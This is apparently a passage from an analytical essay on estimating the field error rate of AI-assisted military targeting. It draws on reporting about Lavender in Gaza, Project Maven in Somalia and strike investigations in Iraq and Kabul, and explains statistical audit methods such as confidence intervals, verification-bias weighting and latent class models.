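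Official totals can have the same defect. In April 2026 the White House listed more than 13,000 targets that US forces had struck in Iran in 38 days, including 1,450 from Iran's industrial base, and claimed that all were legitimate military targets, according to Klare. Taken literally, that claim implies a false nomination rate of zero. But the categories in such a list record only what the planners believed they were striking, not whether they were right.

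### Lavender

All of these problems appear in the case of Lavender, the Israeli system that scores people in Gaza. The main account is *‘Lavender’* (Abraham 2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call. The journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting in the war.

According to these officers, the software learned the characteristics of known fighters from Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It then searched for those characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Officers chose the rating above which a person became a potential target. At its peak, the list of potential targets held about 37,000 people, most of them supposed junior members whom Israel had not tracked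 before the war.

Human Rights Watch cites a February 2023 presentation in which Unit 8200's head of data science described a tool that uses "positive unlabeled learning". Human Rights Watch believes the tool is Lavender or a close relative. In this method, developers label some people as militants and leave everyone else unlabelled. The algorithm learns what distinguishes the labelled group and looks for those features in the rest. The method is standard where confirmed negatives are scarce, but it leaves developers without a set of known civilians in which to count how many the tool wrongly flags. It also depends heavily on the labels. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the people labelled "Hamas operatives" included civil defence workers, and that this made the system more likely to pick civilians.

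The 90 percent figure comes from a check about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff manually examined a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found the system 90 percent accurate in identifying "affiliation with Hamas". The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence behind each name. Until then, the sources said, the army had used the system only as an auxiliary tool.

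If the account is right, the figure is an estimate of precision, and a random sample is a sensible way to get one. With 300 names, sampling error would be only three or four percentage points either way. What the staff counted as correct is a bigger problem. Hamas ran a government, so a police officer or clerk could be affiliated with it without belonging to its armed wing. Abraham's article uses both meanings, and later describes the wrong 10 percent as people outside the military wing. If 15 of every 90 "correct" people were police or civil defence workers who took no part in the fighting, the precision for lawful targets would be 75 percent.

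It is also unclear what the staff checked the names against. They could hardly have visited people in Gaza, so they probably relied on intelligence files. If those files drew on the same intercepted calls as the rating, the files and the rating could agree and both be wrong.

The figure also applies only to the threshold in use when the staff drew the sample. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold". He also said that the system began to flag police officers and civil defence staff when the definition of a Hamas operative widened. As the arithmetic above shows, names added this way are likely to be wrong more often than the average name on the list.

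If 90 percent of the 37,000 listed people were militants, then 3,700 were not, and the system wrongly flagged only about one non-militant in 600. This rough estimate uses a figure from one of Abraham's sources, quoted in +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, who spoke of a suspected 40,000 Hamas militants, or under 2 percent of the population. Such an error rate is possible, because most women and children would presumably score low. But it would be a very good result for software that infers membership from surveillance data, and a broad definition of "affiliation" would make it easier to reach.

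Officers described the later checking as minimal. B. said that at first they checked whether the machine had made a mistake, but eventually they only listened for whether the target's voice was male or female, assuming that the armed groups have no women. He spent about 20 seconds on each target and did dozens a day. This check could catch a woman on the list but not a civilian man. B. still said he trusted the statistical approach more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another officer argued that in war nobody has time to build a case against every junior militant, so the army accepts the margin of error.

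The Israeli military disputes most of this. In its published reply to the Guardian, which had also reported on Lavender, the IDF said it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. The IDF did not mention the 90 percent figure in its reply or give another one.

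The military's denial that it uses any predictive system is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture in which Unit 8200's data science chief, according to Abraham, spoke of ranking results and setting a threshold. It is also hard to reconcile with the military's earlier claim, in OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), that another system, the Gospel, had helped it identify enemy combatants. The claim about independent examination is harder to judge, because the directives may well require it and officers under pressure may still have skipped it. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders cannot fully assess the reports without access to the systems. Six sources with first-hand knowledge are substantial evidence about practice, but they can't establish how every unit worked throughout the war.

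The civilian share of deaths does not establish the error rate either. +972 Magazine reports that an internal Israeli intelligence database implied that 83 percent of Gaza's dead were civilians. That figure is compatible with a precision of 90 percent. If ten strikes on homes each killed the nominated man and five civilians, and nine of the ten men were fighters, precision would be 90 percent and 51 of the 60 dead, or 85 percent, would be civilians. Abraham's sources said that the army at times allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant. The IDF denies approving strikes by such fixed categories.

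### The model's error and the error of the whole process

A strike based on Lavender needed a correct rating, but the army also had to connect the man to a phone, connect the phone to a house, and strike while he was there. According to Abraham, a tracking program called "Where's Daddy?" alerted officers when a target entered his home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function, but considers phone location alone too inaccurate to show that a particular person is in a particular place.

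If Lavender identifies the right man 90 percent of the time, the phone is still his 90 percent of the time, and he is at home when the bomb falls 90 percent of the time, then only about 73 percent of strikes hit the intended fighter. Only the first figure is reported, and the calculation assumes the errors are independent. B. said a common mistake was that a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger, and the army bombed that person at home. Abraham also reports that the army struck some houses when nobody had checked in real time whether the target was there, and he was not. People in these houses died even though the rating may have been correct.

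A careful review process can also have a lower error rate than the model it checks. Suppose 30 of 100 nominations are false. Analysts with independent evidence reject 20 of these and mistakenly reject five correct ones. The false share falls from 30 percent to 13 percent. If the analysts only checked for male voices, the share would stay near 30 percent if most of the people wrongly nominated were men. The same model can therefore have very different field error rates in two armies, or in one army before and after it speeds up its reviews.

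Shoker and Dorsey argue that testers should evaluate the model together with its data and interface, its operators, the command structure and the pace of work. They note that AI companies mostly test language models in static settings, which show little about how tired officers use them in a hierarchy. Testing the whole system would be slow and expensive, and the results would still depend on how closely the exercise resembled the war. But it would at least measure how often the whole system errs, which is what matters to the people being bombed. Press reports trace the Minab strike to an outdated record, which testing an image model by itself would not have exposed.

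The two kinds of error are not always easy to tell apart. Simpson said the Air Force program's failure was "not the algorithm's fault", because people had trained it on the wrong data. The same could be said of Lavender if its trainers labelled civil defence workers as militants. An auditor deciding whether to trust the next order needs the error rate of the whole process. Someone repairing the process also needs to know which step failed, and a single figure such as 90 percent can't show that.

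## Establishing what a strike hit

Calculating a field error rate requires knowing what the strikes hit. Armed forces check video and their own records. Outsiders visit the site, talk to witnesses, or remotely examine satellite images, bomb fragments and social media posts.

| Method | What it can show | What it misses | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage assessment from the air | Where the weapon landed and what collapsed | Who was inside, and what the building was for | The attacking force |
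| Military civilian-harm assessment | Whether a reported death fits the strike logs, the video and the crew's testimony | Deaths nobody reports, strikes the logs leave out | The attacking force |
| Site visits and witnesses | Who lived there, who died, traces of fighters or weapons | What the attackers knew, families who have fled | Whoever holds the ground |
| Open-source investigation | Time, place, damage, type of weapon | Strikes nobody filmed, the reason for the strike | Anyone, until the owners of the material take it down |

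### The view from the air

In September 2015, the US-led coalition against Islamic State bombed two houses in Mosul, the homes of Basim Razzo, an account manager at a telecoms company, and his brother. Razzo survived, but the strike killed his wife, daughter, brother and nephew. *The Uncounted* (Khan and Gopal, 2017), a New York Times investigation, describes the case in detail. The coalition posted a video of the strike with a caption that wrongly called the houses a car-bomb factory. The video was good damage assessment, since it showed direct hits on both intended buildings.

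The coalition also had time to watch the houses before the strike. In an interview with Airwars, a nonprofit that tracks civilian harm, the two journalists said the coalition had internally labelled the site an Islamic State headquarters, a type of target that must meet one of the highest thresholds of evidence. Its drone footage had shown no women or children. But many women stayed indoors under Islamic State, so a family home could look much like a headquarters from above, and more hours of the same footage would not have helped much.

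There is often less footage than this, and the coalition had the least evidence about the strikes it had checked least in advance. According to Waldman and Paradis, the research organisation RAND found that the coalition's casualty staff received far less video of "self-defense" strikes, which skip the normal targeting steps, than of planned ones. When US aircraft struck on behalf of partner forces, the staff had to depend on unreliable assessments by the Iraqi military. An Air Force officer told The New York Times that self-defence strikes made up about 80 percent of sorties by late 2018.

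People can also read the same footage differently. The New York Times reported that a US strike at Baghuz, Syria, in March 2019 killed up to 64 civilians and 16 fighters, while the US military said it killed four civilians and 52 fighters. Waldman and Paradis report that an analyst in the Pentagon inspector general's office could find only two armed people in the video of the crowd.

### Military assessments and their standard of proof

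When someone reports a civilian death, or a crew notices something wrong, the US military carries out a "credibility assessment". Khan and Gopal report that in Iraq, coalition staff first searched the logs for a strike that matched the claim. If they found one, they reviewed drone footage, pilots' videos, internal records and sometimes social media, and decided whether the strike had "more likely than not" killed civilians. They did not routinely send anyone to the site, citing access and security.

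The first step depends on the logs. An Air Force captain who assessed such claims told the journalists that the military had "100 percent accountability" of where its weapons landed. But in the logs, the nearest strike to the water plant in the town of Qaiyara was 600 metres away, and the nearest to the main bridge was 150 metres away. The coalition's own videos showed direct hits on both. A spokesman said that crews had struck several targets near the bridge within an hour and that the log included only one of them. Such gaps matter because the coalition's most common reason for rejecting a claim was that it had no record of a strike at that time and place.

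Even a finding in the family's favour could be overlooked. A coalition assessment found the Razzo claim credible in October 2015, but more than a year later the press office told Khan and Gopal that the log for that day contained nothing, and the four deaths were still missing from the public total. A spokesman called this "an administrative oversight".

The standard of proof also lowers the count. Suppose staff assess ten reported deaths and correctly judge each one 40 percent likely to be real. About four of the ten people probably died in the strikes, but none of the claims passes the "more likely than not" test, so the official count is zero. The test is sensible for deciding a single claim, but the number of claims that pass it is not an estimate of total deaths. The test also reverses the presumption of civilian status that applies before a strike, because staff who remain in doubt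 afterward record no civilian death.

A bigger limitation is that these assessments cover whether civilians died, not whether the target was lawful. A bomb that destroys an innocent family's house while they are away kills nobody and may never lead to an assessment, even though the target was falsely nominated, just as in the strike on the Razzos.

Still, armed forces sometimes admit large errors. In a report that Congress required, the Pentagon acknowledged killing more than 140 civilians in two strikes in Yemen in 2025, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). Airwars had documented the U.S. campaign there strike by strike.

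### The field study in Iraq

Khan and Gopal wanted to count all the airstrikes in an area, including the successful ones, not just those that had led to complaints. They chose three places that Islamic State had recently lost: the centre of the small town of Shura, the centre of Qaiyara, and Aden, a crowded neighbourhood in eastern Mosul. They used satellite images from before and after the fighting to find destroyed buildings, and excluded any that ground combat or demolition had damaged. They visited all 103 remaining airstrike sites.

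At each site they interviewed witnesses and searched the rubble for bomb fragments and for signs of Islamic State, such as weapons, literature or the remains of fighters. They mapped the surrounding streets door to door to find houses that members of the group had used. They also obtained more than 100 sets of coordinates that informants had passed on as suspected Islamic State sites. They checked each reported death with local officials, security forces or health workers. Then they gave the coordinates of all 103 sites to Air Force analysts at the coalition's air headquarters in Qatar, who compared them with the strike log.

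| Strikes | Number | Strikes that killed civilians | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sites in the sample | 103 | about 1 in 5 | 75 |
| Within 600 metres of a logged coalition strike | 65 | 15 | at least 54 |
| Within 50 metres of a logged coalition strike | 30 | 6 | at least 21 |

The distances matter because the Iraqi Air Force was also bombing the same places. The analysts accepted only the 30 closest matches as probable coalition strikes, but the rate of deadly strikes is about one in five under any of these definitions. Khan and Gopal's rate is 31 times as high as the coalition's own for Iraq at the time, which listed 89 deadly strikes out of more than 14,000, or about one in 157.

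The figure of 31 probably overstates the gap, because the coalition's total covers the whole country, presumably including strikes on open ground, while all three areas in the sample were built up. Comparing the two counts for the same strikes is fairer, because the result does not depend on how typical the three areas were. Khan told Airwars that the coalition had acknowledged none of the 75 deaths, and none of the 21 from strikes within 50 metres of its own logged positions.

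Gopal thinks the sample is, if anything, too favourable to the coalition. It includes no strikes from western Mosul, where the fighting was worst, or from after December 2016, when more commanders gained the authority to call in strikes. The coalition also had better informants in this region than in some others. Families of Islamic State members had fled or were in camps, so their dead children are probably missing from the count. But three areas are few for estimating a national rate, and the results varied a lot between them. In Qaiyara, 13 of 40 strikes killed civilians. If the overall rate was one in five, only about eight of the other 63 did. Khan noted that most civilians had left Shura before the heaviest bombing, which kept deaths low there regardless of how well the coalition chose its targets.

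The study also comes closer than most to measuring false nominations. In about a third of the deadly strikes, there was an Islamic State target nearby. In about half, or roughly ten strikes, the journalists could find none. Those ten are about one in ten of the whole sample. Strikes on the wrong building that killed nobody would add to this figure, but some of the ten may have had a real target that moved. In one case, an informant had seen a mortar under trees near Qaiyara's rail yard and passed on the coordinates. The mortar was gone by the time the coalition acted, and the strike killed five members of a family in a house nearby.

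All of these strikes took place before Project Maven's software reached Iraq in December 2017, so the study provides a rough baseline for targeting without it. To show that software has made targeting better or worse, researchers would need to do a similar count of more recent strikes and reach the sites soon after the fighting. Khan and Gopal could visit the sites only because Iraqi forces had retaken the ground and let them in.

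### Reconstruction from a distance

Investigators who cannot reach a site have to rely on what people there photograph, film and remember. A fragment may be enough to establish who carried out an attack. After a strike in northern Somalia killed two men in November 2026, weapons analysts told The Guardian that a tail fin in the photographs most likely came from a Chinese-made guided bomb. Earlier reports said the United Arab Emirates had bought bombs of this kind. News' *US-UAE covert drone strikes in Somalia reportedly killed civilians* (2026) reports that US Africa Command denied carrying out a strike that day and that the Emirates did not respond. A relative said the men had been collecting frankincense. Investigators can't tell from the fin whether that is true or why anyone chose the men as a target.

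The US military agrees that it struck the area of Jamaame, in southern Somalia, but does not agree that it killed civilians. The Guardian reconstructed the events of 15 November 2025 from photographs, videos, witnesses and X-rays of children's shrapnel wounds. It concluded that the attack had killed at least 12 civilians, eight of them children, according to elDiarioAR's *Asesinados al volver del colegio*, a Spanish version of the investigation. Africa Command found that the available information did not meet its standard, a "preponderance of evidence". UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes*, which relays Al Jazeera, adds that the command did not say whether it had interviewed witnesses.

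A monitoring network led by the UN refugee agency also recorded 12 civilian deaths around Jamaame, but its figure covers 16 to 18 November, after the strike, and includes people who died in ground fighting. The matching number is not confirmation, because the two groups of 12 may not be the same people.

Over many strikes, such disagreements add up to very different totals. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that declared or likely US actions have killed between 91 and 167 civilians in Somalia since 2007, counting only incidents that US forces have confirmed or for which Airwars considers the local reporting fair. Africa Command acknowledges six, according to a Guardian investigation relayed by Al Jazeera's Arabic site. Some of the gap would exist even if both worked carefully, because Airwars counts deaths that local sources report and Africa Command counts deaths it regards as proven.

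### Kabul, August 2021

Outside investigators can establish what a strike hit, as they did after a US drone killed an aid worker and nine other civilians in Kabul. General Mark Milley, then the most senior US officer, at first defended it as a "righteous strike" and cited secondary explosions as a sign that the aid worker's car had carried a bomb. The New York Times traced the man's day through interviews with his colleagues and family, and obtained security-camera footage of him filling water containers at his office. Weapons experts who studied the scene for the newspaper found no evidence of a second large explosion. A week after the article appeared, the head of Central Command admitted that the strike had been a mistake.

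Milley's first account shows how damage assessment can go wrong when the assessors already believe the target was valid. A second flash from a burning car can have several causes, but it looked like proof of explosives to someone who expected them.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, then reviewed the strike. In November 2021 he called it an honest mistake and said he had found no violation of law, including the law of war. He blamed confirmation bias, errors in execution and breakdowns in communication. The video showed a child at the site about two minutes before the launch, but he said someone watching in real time could easily have missed the child.

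In effect, Said found that the order rested on a factual error but did not break the law. Journalists could establish the error without the military's help because they could reach the driver's employer, his relatives and the wreckage. But they could not test the legal finding while the full report remained classified.

There is no public evidence that AI selected the car. Just Security suggests that an algorithm trained on car bombs could have flagged the loading of the jugs, but acknowledges that nobody outside the military can know how the target was chosen.

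### Barisha, October 2019

In Barisha, a village in north-western Syria, by contrast, a journalist has reported a specific role for Maven, but the status of the people in the vehicle attacked there is still in dispute. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a joint investigation by Airwars and The Intercept, bases its account of Maven's role on a claim in Katrina Manson's book about the project. US special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, and most surveillance was focused on it. Maven's software detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

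The strike killed two men, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Their friend Barakat, who lost his right arm, told the US broadcaster NPR that the three had finished a day's work at an olive press and were driving home. The US military rejected his claim. It opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results.

If Barakat's account is true, this was a false nomination even though the software worked as designed. It correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake would lie in the next step, when someone decided that the people inside were hostile. A test of detection accuracy would score this case as a success, and might even credit the software with finding a vehicle that people had overlooked.

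An auditor would want to know what the software displayed, what else the commander knew about the vehicle, and how much time he had. The unpublished review might contain this information, but Barakat cannot provide it, and a visit to the site would not have revealed it.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Single cases like these cannot show whether Maven made wrong strikes more common. To examine this, Airwars and The Intercept compared strikes in Somalia attributed to the United States in the two years before and the two years after December 2017. Maven's image-recognition models reached US forces there that month, according to Manson. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the results, which come from Airwars' records of local and official reports.

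| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike (calculated from the rows above) | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Deaths more than tripled, but most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19. The share of harmful strikes also rose, from one in seven to one in five, but one in seven of 64 strikes is about nine incidents, and with numbers this small such a change can easily arise by chance.

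Even a larger and clearer increase could not be attributed to Maven with confidence, because the US government changed its rules for strikes in Somalia at nearly the same time. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of the country "areas of active hostilities", which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The White House would not confirm or deny the change, but Donald Bolduc, a retired brigadier general who then headed US special operations in Africa, told The Intercept (2020) that the "burden of proof as to who could be targeted" had changed dramatically.

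According to The Nation's *Death From Above*, US forces could now attack anyone they deemed a member of the armed group al-Shabab, whereas previously the person also had to pose a threat to the United States. Fewer agencies had to vet a strike in advance. Bot Mutiny adds that lower-ranking commanders could now approve strikes and that the military used private contractors more. Each of these changes could have increased the number of strikes and the risk to civilians without any software. Maven was also meant to find more targets and strike them faster, so either the software or these changes could explain such a rise.

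The dates make the effects of the looser rules and of Maven even harder to separate. The looser rules took effect about nine months before Maven arrived in December 2017, so the period before Maven includes strikes under both the old and new rules. It would be better to compare those nine months with the period after Maven arrived, since the main rules were the same in both. But one of the two periods would contain very few strikes, and the war was also changing.

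The change of rules may have lowered the military's count of civilian deaths even if the real number rose. Experts told The Intercept in 2020 that looser targeting standards could lead the military to count more dead civilians as combatants. If so, a comparison based on the military's figures could make Maven look better than it was.

Palantir responded to the investigation by saying that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians". The Somalia data neither support nor refute that claim, since deaths might have risen even more without the software. The most useful comparison would be between strikes with and without Maven, in the same months and under the same rules. Outsiders cannot make that comparison because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Even if it did, they would need to know why commanders used the software for some strikes and not others.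 If commanders used it mainly in unfamiliar areas, for instance, those strikes might have gone wrong more often anyway.

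## Estimating an error rate from checked orders

Investigators who can establish what individual strikes hit can estimate a field error rate by checking some orders and generalising to the rest. How far they can generalise depends mainly on how they chose which orders to check. Neither the US nor the Israeli military has published an audit of this kind, so the audits below are invented, and their figures are illustrative unless they come from a named study.

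### A random sample

Suppose an army has carried out 2,000 AI-produced orders. An auditor has a computer pick 200 of them at random, investigates each one, and finds that 20 of the targets were not lawful. The best estimate of the error rate for all 2,000 is 10 percent. Another draw might have contained 15 errors or 26, so the auditor also needs a confidence interval, which is a range calculated so that it would contain the true rate in about 95 of every 100 samples drawn this way. For 20 errors in 200, the interval runs from about 6.6 to 14.9 percent. These limits come from Wilson's formula, where *p* is the error rate in the sample, *n* is the number of orders checked, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval:

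```
( p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )
```

Many textbooks teach a simpler formula, the Wald interval, which is *p* plus or minus 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). It gives 5.8 to 14.2 percent here, which is close, but *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) advises against it for general use because its reliability is erratic. The same problem occurs in language model testing, where *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that the usual error bars tend to be far too narrow when a test has fewer than a few hundred cases, and an audit of strikes will rarely have more than that.

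The width of the interval depends on how many orders the auditor checks, but very little on how many the army carried out. Checking 200 orders out of 20,000 is almost as informative as checking 200 out of 2,000. To halve the width, the auditor has to check about four times as many orders.

If an auditor checks 50 orders and finds no errors, the Wald formula gives an interval from zero to zero, which is absurd. If the true error rate were 6 percent, the chance of 50 correct orders in a row would be 0.94⁵⁰, or about 4.5 percent. So 50 clean orders make a rate much above 6 percent unlikely, but they can't rule out 3 or 4 percent. Medical researchers use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at 3/*n* when a sample of size *n* contains no events and *n* is more than about 30. By this rule, an army needs about 300 checked orders without an error to claim a rate below 1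 percent.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which gives the rule for drug trials, recommends first asking how thoroughly anyone looked for harm. Fifty checks that find no error are weak evidence of a low error rate if the investigators only watched aerial video, because video would not have exposed most errors. The list from which orders are sampled also has to be complete. The coalition's strike log in Iraq omitted some strikes, so a random sample from it could not include them.

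### Orders that share a source

Wilson's formula treats each order as a separate piece of evidence. But if one old target file supplied ten of the orders, a single mistake in how someone compiled the file could make several of them wrong at once. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

```
design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ
```

Here *m* is the number of checked orders per source, and *ρ* measures how alike the results from one source are, from 0 (no more alike than any others) to 1 (all the same). Suppose the 200 orders came from 20 target files, ten from each, and *ρ* is 0.3. The design effect is then 3.7, so the sample gives as much information as about 54 independent orders, and the interval widens to roughly 4.5 to 21 percent.

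Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect on a language model solving school maths problems. Many of the problems shared a template and differed only in names and numbers. Across samples of 100 problems, the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of the model's score was about 2.7 percentage points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates. Ordinary 95 percent intervals, calculated as if the problems were unrelated, contained the true score in only 51 percent of the ten-template samples.

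An auditor should therefore take a few orders from each of many sources. With a sample from only one command or database, the auditor can't estimate how much commands or databases differ. Qiu estimates *ρ* from earlier evaluations and widens the interval accordingly, which brought the intervals for the model's average score close to 95 percent reliability. An army could use this method only if it had results from its own earlier audits.

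### Orders nobody can resolve

Investigators will not be able to establish the facts behind every order they sample. The site may be behind enemy lines, or the only people who knew who lived there may be dead. Suppose the auditor resolves 120 of the 200 sampled orders and finds 12 errors among them, leaving 80 orders unresolved.

The error rate in the sample is between 6 and 46 percent, because 80 of the 200 orders are unresolved. It is 6 percent (12 errors) if all 80 were correct and 46 percent (92 errors) if all 80 were wrong. Reporting 10 percent, based on the 12 errors among the 120 resolved orders, assumes that the unresolved orders are wrong as often as the resolved ones. Sampling error adds to the uncertainty at both ends of the range. A larger sample would not bring the bounds closer together. If the auditor drew 2,000 orders and the same proportions held, the bounds would still be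 6 and 46 percent.

An auditor can narrow the bounds by making an assumption about the open cases and defending it. If other evidence suggests that 10 to 30 percent of them were wrong, the sample contains 20 to 36 errors, an error rate of 10 to 18 percent. Readers who find that assumption too generous can substitute their own.

The direction of the bias is hard to guess. A case may stay unresolved because the enemy sealed off a real weapons depot, or because the strike hit a family and no relative survived to complain. It is better to investigate a random selection of the open cases much more thoroughly. If the auditor picks 20 of the 80, resolves them all and finds six errors, the estimate for the 80 is 24 errors, and the whole sample's estimated rate rises from 10 to 18 percent. Because 20 cases are few, the sample's actual rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 27 percent. But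 that range is narrower than before, and it no longer depends on a guess about the open cases.

### Why complaints mislead

Armed forces and journalists usually start by checking orders that drew complaints, which are wrong more often than the rest. Medical statisticians call this problem verification bias. Doctors order the costly or invasive procedure that settles a diagnosis mostly for patients with a positive test result, as *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* explains, so the test's accuracy among verified patients can differ a lot from its accuracy among all patients.

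An auditor can correct the estimate by checking some orders that drew complaints and some that didn't, then weighting the results by group size. In this invented example, 100 of 1,000 orders drew a complaint, and the auditor picks orders at random within each group.

| | Orders | Checked | Found wrong | Orders each check represents | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 100 | 50 | 20 | 2 | 40 |
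| No complaint | 900 | 90 | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 140 | 23 | | 70 |

The weighted estimate is 70 errors in 1,000 orders, or 7 percent. This method is called inverse probability weighting because each checked order counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. An auditor who looked only at complaints would report an error rate of 40 percent. One who added up all the checks without weighting them would report 23 out of 140, or 16 percent, because complaints make up a far larger share of the sample than of all orders. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes another method, from the statisticians Begg and Greenes, which uses the error rate among checked cases in each group to fill in the unchecked ones. In a simple case like this, it gives the same answer as inverse probability weighting.

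The weighted figure is also less certain than one would expect from the number of checks. Nearly half the estimated errors come from three bad orders that nobody had complained about, and finding a fourth would have raised the overall rate by a percentage point. The auditor could reduce this uncertainty by shifting some checks from orders with complaints to orders without them, though most of those checks will find nothing wrong.

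Weighting can't correct for orders that had no chance of being selected for the audit. If investigators check only orders that drew complaints, they can't weight those checks to estimate the error rate among the rest. If they visit only safe sites, they can't estimate the error rate at unsafe ones unless safety is unrelated to error. And if they check only the software's nominations, they can estimate how many were false but not how many targets it missed, because finding missed targets requires looking at people and buildings the software did not flag.

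### Fewer checks for the same precision

Researchers who evaluate AI models often have many test cases but few reliable labels, because an expert has to label each case by hand. They have developed active testing, which concentrates the labelling on the cases likely to be most informative. A computer picks each case with a known probability, usually a higher one when the predicted error is large, and then weights the results to correct for the uneven selection.

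Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, add cheap predictions to this method. Suppose an automated reviewer reads the files of all 2,000 orders and predicts that 12 percent were wrong. Investigators then check a random 200 and find that 16 percent were wrong. For these same 200, the automated reviewer had predicted 14 percent. The sample therefore seems to contain slightly more suspicious orders than the army's orders as a whole, and the auditor subtracts the difference:

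```
estimate = 16% − (14% − 12%) = 14%
```

The automated reviewer can be inaccurate without biasing the estimate, because the human checks set its level and the reviewer's predictions only correct for a sample that happens to be unrepresentative. The predictions help more when they correlate more strongly with the truth. If the correlation is 0.8 and the correction has the right strength, the variance of the estimate falls by 64 percent, equivalent to having nearly three times as many checks. If the correlation is weak, a full correction can make the estimate less precise, so Ashouritaklimi and colleagues suggest half-strength as a safer setting.

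In tests on tabular data and image classification, the method outperformed earlier ones. Every case the computer selected in those tests came with a correct label, but an auditor may select an order and then be unable to reach the site. Filling the gap with the automated reviewer's prediction would bring back the bias that the method avoids. Still, an army that can investigate only a hundred strikes would learn more from those investigations by using this method, provided every order has some chance of being selected.

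### Two reviewers and no ground truth

Sometimes an auditor has no ground truth, only the opinions of people who reviewed the files. Under certain assumptions, the auditor can still estimate both the error rate and each reviewer's reliability from where the reviewers agree and disagree. The statisticians Hui and Walter published the best-known version of this method in 1980 for medical tests. It requires two reviewers and two groups of cases with different error rates.

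Suppose reviewers A and B each judge 1,000 orders from each of two districts, without talking to each other:

| | District 1 | District 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both judge the order wrong | 57 | 198 |
| Only A does | 113 | 182 |
| Only B does | 93 | 102 |
| Neither does | 737 | 518 |

There are six unknowns, namely the error rate in each district, the share of real errors that each reviewer catches, and the share of correct orders that each wrongly condemns. The table also supplies six independent numbers, three per district, because the fourth follows from the total. Solving the equations gives error rates of 10 percent in District 1 and 40 percent in District 2. A catches 80 percent of the errors and B catches 60 percent, and each condemns 10 percent of the correct orders. (A mirror-image solution also fits, in which both reviewers are worse than guessing, and the auditor has to rule it out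 by common sense.)

An auditor can also group cases by the scores that a model gave them, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) does, instead of by district. With three or more reviewers, the auditor needs only one group if they use a statistical model that Dawid and Skene proposed in 1979. A computer can fit this model by taking the majority opinion on each case as a provisional answer and scoring every reviewer against those answers. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to the reviewers who scored well, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

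Both methods assume conditional independence, meaning that, given the truth about an order, one reviewer's mistake makes another's no more likely. Reviewers of military orders will often violate this assumption because they read the same files. Hui and Walter also assume that each reviewer is equally accurate in both groups.

Suppose another 100 orders in each district are wrong because a database still lists a converted building as a barracks, and both reviewers rely on that database. They judge these orders exactly as they judge correct ones, so every count in the table stays the same. The method still gives error rates of 10 and 40 percent, but the true rates are 20 and 50 percent. Adding a third or fourth reviewer who uses the same database would make the auditor more confident without revealing the mistake.

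Milder dependence also causes trouble. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, a simulation study, found that wrongly assuming independence produced biased estimates and unreliable intervals. Assuming independence was still much better than treating one imperfect test as the truth, which is what an auditor does by accepting a single reviewer's verdict. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) applied Hui and Walter's method to two computer models that predicted people's incomes. The method's estimate of the share of high earners was close to the real share, but the 95 percent intervals for the models' error rates all missed the true values.

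AI models tend to make the same mistakes, so an army that asks several of them does not get independent opinions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to more than 99 percent of the questions both missed. More accurate models had more errors in common. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model.

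If an auditor knows which reviewers relied on the same source, a model can account for that dependence. *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (2015) assigns each group of related classifiers a hidden common source and assumes independence only between groups. Five analysts who used the same database then count as little more than one opinion, and an analyst who visited the site counts as a second. If all the reviewers used the database, there is no second group to compare them with.

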